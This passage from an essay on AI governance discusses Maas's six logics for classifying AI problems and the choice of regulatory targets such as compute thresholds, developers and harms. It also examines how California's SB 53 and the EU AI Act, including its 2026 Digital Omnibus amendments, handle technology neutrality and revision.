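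One reply is that much of the necessary knowledge is not about AI. To classify the Medicare breach, the government needs people who know what was in the files, people who know the law on hacking, and people who can judge OpenAI's technical account. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* makes the related point that the expertise needed to reduce harms often lies outside the companies that develop AI. A small central unit could also classify incidents for several departments, so that each would not need its own specialists. Rayón-Viña's question about funding still needs an answer, because experts who depend on AI companies for money might favour the classification that costs those companies least.

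The choice of classification affects who pays. In the Medicare case, the government would pay to secure the portal, while OpenAI would pay for most of the safety measures. Rayón-Viña complains that Maas, in discussing governance disruption, says too little about who gains and who loses from each reform. The same question arises for all six logics. Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of "we" in the book and objects that the word obscures the differences between states, international institutions and technology companies. A few private firms decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards, and they may have little incentive to work towards a common end.

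Governments also describe the problem in ways that suit their aims. In debates on automated decision-making, the United States has stressed an innovation gap, the European Union a lack of trust and China a risk to stability. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* finds a similar division over what counts as adequate AI governance, with the EU prioritizing rights, the United States innovation and China state control. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, argue that even the EU's approach treats technology as the solution to social problems, as the industry does.

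A fixed list of logics can make a self-serving choice easier to spot, though it cannot keep politics out of the choice. If a minister talks only about an innovation gap, critics can use the list to ask about safety or security. Officials could also publish who would gain and who would lose under each classification. These checks help, but the list does not rank the logics, and Chesterman notes that Maas declines to discuss substantive values or goals for AI regimes because these may change. Without such goals, nobody can decide whether easier health research is worth a slightly higher risk of a breach.

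In *‘Solving for X?’* (2021), Maas and Hin-Yan Liu argue that work on pre-defined problems may be necessary but is not sufficient for AI. They also want "problem-finding" research, which looks for ways AI might disrupt governance itself and considers the long-term paths society could take. Their argument is about AI governance in general, but it also applies to the six logics, since these are known types of problem.

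Companion chatbots show why it can be hard to identify the kind of problem. When a teenager comes to depend on one, no attacker is involved, and the product may be working as its makers intended. An analyst can call this dependence an ethical challenge, but that category also covers the software that rejects mothers, so it gives little guidance on what to do about either problem.

The six logics should last longer than a list of applications because they concern how problems arise. People will still act maliciously, and still lose control of machines, when today's products are gone. Analysts can also add a seventh logic if enough cases fit badly. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) rejects the idea that lawmakers get only one chance to regulate AI. Lawmakers don't have to settle their categories for good either. But somebody has to record the cases that fit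 badly, because officials who must tick one of six boxes on a form may never notice that a new kind of problem has appeared.

Nobody seems to have tested the six logics empirically. Rayón-Viña wrote in 2026 that Maas's framework had yet to be turned into empirical research. About two years after submitting his dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, Maas wrote in a post that most of its analysis had held up "very well, fairly well, or functionally well". That is his assessment of his own work, and it is not evidence that officials make better decisions with his categories. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* points out that most AI governance frameworks are too new for anybody to evaluate their outcomes, and that it is hard to trace an improvement back to a particular regulation.

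Researchers could also test the approach against competing schemes, such as the division by product component that Tomic and Stimac propose. A small first experiment would not require waiting for outcomes. Researchers could give the same incident reports to officials in different departments and see whether they choose the same logics and propose similar remedies. If the officials often disagreed, the result would depend more on who classified the incident than on the incident itself.

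## Choosing what a rule covers and keeping it up to date

A binding rule must specify whom it binds. If a government wants to stop careless AI agents from damaging power stations, its drafters must define which programs and companies the rule covers, and many of the terms they use will be technical. A critic can therefore object that although Bennett Moses removed technology from the reasons for a rule, it returns in the rule's definitions. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that AI's opacity, autonomy and systemic risks require technology-specific governance, and that Easterbrook was wrong to think general legal principles suffice.

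The objection is right about drafting, but a rule can name a technology without that technology being the reason for the rule. A seat-belt law uses the word "car" as a convenient way to identify the people at risk, and an AI law can likewise use technical terms to identify the activity or harm that worries lawmakers. The practical questions are how closely a term matches that activity or harm, how easily a company can avoid being covered by it, and who corrects it when it no longer matches.

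### Five possible targets

In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that lawmakers should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to set the scope of a law. A good legal definition covers what lawmakers mean to cover and little else, and it lets people work out whether the law applies to them. Schuett finds no definition of AI that meets these requirements. He proposes that lawmakers name the risk they want to reduce and then define its main sources. A source might be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physically interacting with the surroundings.

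The regulatory target, meaning the thing a rule is about, can also be a company or a harm. The options compare roughly as follows.

| Target | Legal certainty | Ease of evasion | How early it allows action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique, such as neural networks | High at first, lower as methods change | Easy, if another method gives the same result | During development |
| Model, such as one above a level of training computation | High, because the developer can count the computation | Moderate, because a developer can stop just below the line | Before release |
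| Use, such as sorting job applications | Moderate, because products with many uses fit badly | Moderate, because a seller can describe the purpose narrowly | Before that use begins |
| Developer, such as one above a level of spending | High, because company accounts show it | Fairly hard, if the law counts affiliates | Before any particular model exists |
| Harm, such as injury from an unreasonable risk | Low until courts have decided some cases | Hard, because changing the technique doesn't help | Mostly afterwards, though fear of liability works earlier |

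In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should target developers, specifically the few companies at the frontier of AI development. Regulators could identify these companies by criteria such as research spending. Many of the dangers they have in mind depend on what happens inside such a company, including how well it guards its models and how its staff use a model before release. A rule about released models would miss much of this. But their proposal could miss a small firm that adapts a powerful downloadable model in a dangerous way, because the firm might never come near the spending threshold.

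California combined several targets in SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The statute covers developers of "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this risk by harm, roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

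The revenue test spares companies that could not afford the paperwork, but revenue is a questionable measure of danger. A new company may raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. A test based on research spending would cover that company.

### How the AI Act came to name a kind of model

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 mainly regulated AI systems by purpose. It set strict duties for purposes such as scoring exams or assessing migrants, and light duties or none for most others. The Commission called the draft future-proof and said its definition of AI was as technology-neutral as possible. Technology neutrality means writing rules about functions and effects without naming or favouring particular techniques.

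OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) explains that the draft had no sensible place for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The same model could help diagnose a patient, write a poem and produce software, so nobody could assign it to one risk level in advance. Schrepel thinks no amount of flexible interpretation could have saved the scheme, because its basic assumption that each system has a purpose no longer held.

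Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, responded with a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. Every provider of such a model must document it, publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. The Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

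France, Germany and Italy opposed the two tiers during the negotiations, arguing that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". The Center for Data Innovation also appealed to neutrality, but it was in effect asking for a more technology-specific law. It complained that the Act's definition of AI was too broad, because only machine-learning systems that nobody can interpret raised new concerns.

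Ojanen examined these arguments in a 2025 study of nine policy documents, including the final Act. Industry tended to use "future-proof" to mean that the law would leave room for new products, while civil society groups used it to mean that the protections would last. Ojanen concludes that the chapter on general-purpose models departed from neutrality but made the Act more durable, because the Act would have been badly out of date without it. On this account, durability depends on whether a provision widens or narrows the law's reach as technology develops.

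This is a judgment about the Act's text, and Ojanen accepts that the Act's durability is so far only potential. Schrepel points out that lawmakers could make the repair only because the Act was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared. The new chapter closed a gap that people could already see, which is weak evidence that it will fit later developments.

### What a compute threshold measures

Engineers estimate the computation used in training with a short formula:

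training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10^25. With 200 billion parameters, the estimate is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption of systemic risk applies. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it if trained on 17 trillion tokens. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP with 15 trillion tokens, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

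The advantages of a threshold like this are that the developer can calculate the figure before training begins and that nobody has to predict what customers will do with the model.

But the figure measures the work that went into a model, which is only indirectly related to its effect on people. A company could build a companion chatbot on the 100-billion-parameter model and reach millions of teenagers, while only a few chemists might use the larger one. The estimate also leaves out much of what developers can do after training, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, or connecting it to a web browser and letting it run code. As training methods improve, developers can get more capability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold will miss some capable models. It may also start to cover unremarkable ones as computation becomes cheaper and large training runs become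 routine.

The Act deals with part of this problem. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk. The criteria for designation include how many businesses and other users the model has. Compute therefore works as an early filter, and regulators can consider evidence of impact once it is available.

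### Why careful wording is not enough

David Collingridge described the problem of when to regulate a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, lawmakers could easily change its course, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and people depend on it, so it is hard to change. In AI, lawmakers act early when they set rules for large models and wait when they rely on liability.

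A rule worded neutrally enough to fit technologies that don't exist yet may be too general to be useful. Bennett Moses gave an example about car brakes in 2007. A rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes favours one product, while a rule that every car must stop within a certain distance on a wet road treats all existing brakes fairly. But the second rule would still exclude a future car that brakes poorly but bounces harmlessly off anything it hits. Lawmakers could instead require everyone to act so as to preserve human life, but that would give car designers no guidance.

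She advises drafting rules at the highest level of generality that still works in practice, which is sometimes quite low. When Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927, giving each station its own frequency was the only way to prevent interference, so a more technology-neutral law would not have worked. For AI, a rule that says "make AI safe" is too general to be useful, just like one that says "preserve human life". A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is as specific as a rule that names anti-lock brakes (ABS), and it may become just as outdated.

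Bennett Moses concludes that neutrality should be a property of the whole legal system, and that drafting alone cannot achieve it. A legislature can set a fairly general goal and let an expert agency write the detailed rules, because an agency can usually revise them faster. Judges can interpret rules according to their purpose. Law reform bodies can look for rules that no longer fit, and her article gives them a seven-step procedure for comparing new activities with the purposes of existing rules. She admits that agencies have limits too, since one with power over vehicles could do nothing about a new way of travelling that didn't use a vehicle.

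The American legal scholar Paul Ohm defends technology-specific laws on democratic grounds in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). If a statute lets the police listen to telephone calls and people then move to another medium, the police have to ask the legislature for a new power, and elected representatives have to debate the issue again. A technology-neutral statute would extend the power to the new medium without another debate.

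Ohm's argument is strongest for laws that give the state power, because an outdated surveillance law leaves citizens with more privacy until the legislature updates it, and the police have a strong reason to ask for an update. But an outdated safety law leaves people exposed, and the companies it was meant to restrain may prefer that it stay outdated. Ojanen suggests sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. These would guarantee a debate, but if the legislature could not agree, the protection would disappear.

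### Who can revise the AI Act

Schrepel reviewed eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria of adaptability. The criteria cover whether regulators monitor a law's effects, what triggers a review, which parts the Commission can change and by what procedure, and whether an institution is responsible for learning from the results. About three quarters of the laws require some data collection, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for the largest platforms. Six of the eight use phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews easy to avoid. In all eight, only the Commission can initiate a revision. Schrepel summarises these findings in a shorter article, *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025).

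The last finding reflects the EU's structure more than these laws, since the EU treaties give the Commission a near-monopoly on proposing legislation. The criteria also measure what the laws provide for on paper, so a law's score may not predict whether or how quickly it changes in practice. Schrepel himself warns that rules officials can alter at will threaten legal certainty.

The power to revise the AI Act varies by provision. A delegated act lets the Commission change or supplement less essential parts of a law without new legislation.

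| Part of the AI Act | How it can change |
|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system (Article 3) | New legislation only |
| Banned practices (Article 5) | New legislation only, after a yearly assessment |
| High-risk uses within the areas already listed (Annex III) | Delegated act, to add or remove a use |
| New high-risk areas | New legislation only, after a review every four years |
| Compute threshold (Article 51) | Delegated act |

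Both Ojanen and Schrepel misdescribe some of these powers. Ojanen writes that the Commission can update the definition of AI by delegated act, but Article 3, which contains the definition, is not among the provisions listed in the European Commission's *Article 97*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. The 2021 draft did let the Commission amend an annex of AI techniques on which the definition relied, but the final Act has no such annex. Ojanen also worries that delegated acts escape parliamentary oversight. They involve less debate than legislation, but either Parliament or the Council can block one by objecting within three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt them.

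Schrepel's shorter article, by contrast, makes the Act look more rigid than it is. He writes that the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them. In fact, Article 7(3) allows it to remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. He also writes that delegated acts can modify only annexes, although they can also change the compute threshold, which is in the body of the Act. Finally, he writes that the Commission "may" propose revisions under Article 112, but the wording is "shall, if necessary". This error matters less because the Commission still judges what is necessary.

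*Article 112* requires the European Commission to assess the bans and the high-risk list every year and send its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Act's numbers and lists are fairly easy to update, but its basic categories are not. If a new kind of AI made the category of "general-purpose model" as unhelpful as ChatGPT made the 2021 risk levels, the EU would need new legislation.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

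The EU has already amended the AI Act once, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Full legislation can therefore be quicker than Schrepel suggests when he writes of procedures "taking years", although an August 2026 deadline gave everyone involved a reason to hurry.

That deadline was for the rules on high-risk uses, which the Omnibus postponed. Rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

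The late standards show a drawback of technology-neutral drafting. The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, such as accuracy and human oversight, and relies on European standards bodies to explain how companies can meet them. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The more technology-specific rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with a code of practice to guide companies. The Omnibus did not suspend or defer those rules, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

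Lawmakers also kept the definition of an AI system, but they clarified what counts as a "safety component", a term that helps decide which products are high-risk. They thought the term's old definition was unclear and risked covering too much, two of the problems on Bennett Moses's list. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it is meant only for convenience or efficiency. Since the provider determines the intended purpose, a company may be tempted to describe a safety feature as a convenience.

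The Omnibus also gave the Commission a delegated power to limit some of the Act's duties for products where other EU laws already give equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027.

The most substantial addition is a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers justified the ban by citing "technological and societal developments", including the spread of "nudification" apps. This reasoning is close to what Bennett Moses recommends.

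The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. It does not stop developers from building general image-making capabilities, and it doesn't depend on any particular technique or amount of computation. What counts as a reasonable precaution depends on the state of the art, so the standard can rise without an amendment. The drawback is that providers may not know whether their filters are good enough until a regulator or court decides.

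Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only gave itself more time. This criticism seems too harsh for the new ban but fair for most of the high-risk rules, whose dates changed much more than their content. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the missing standards, on quality management. If the others are not ready by December 2027, companies will face the same problem again.
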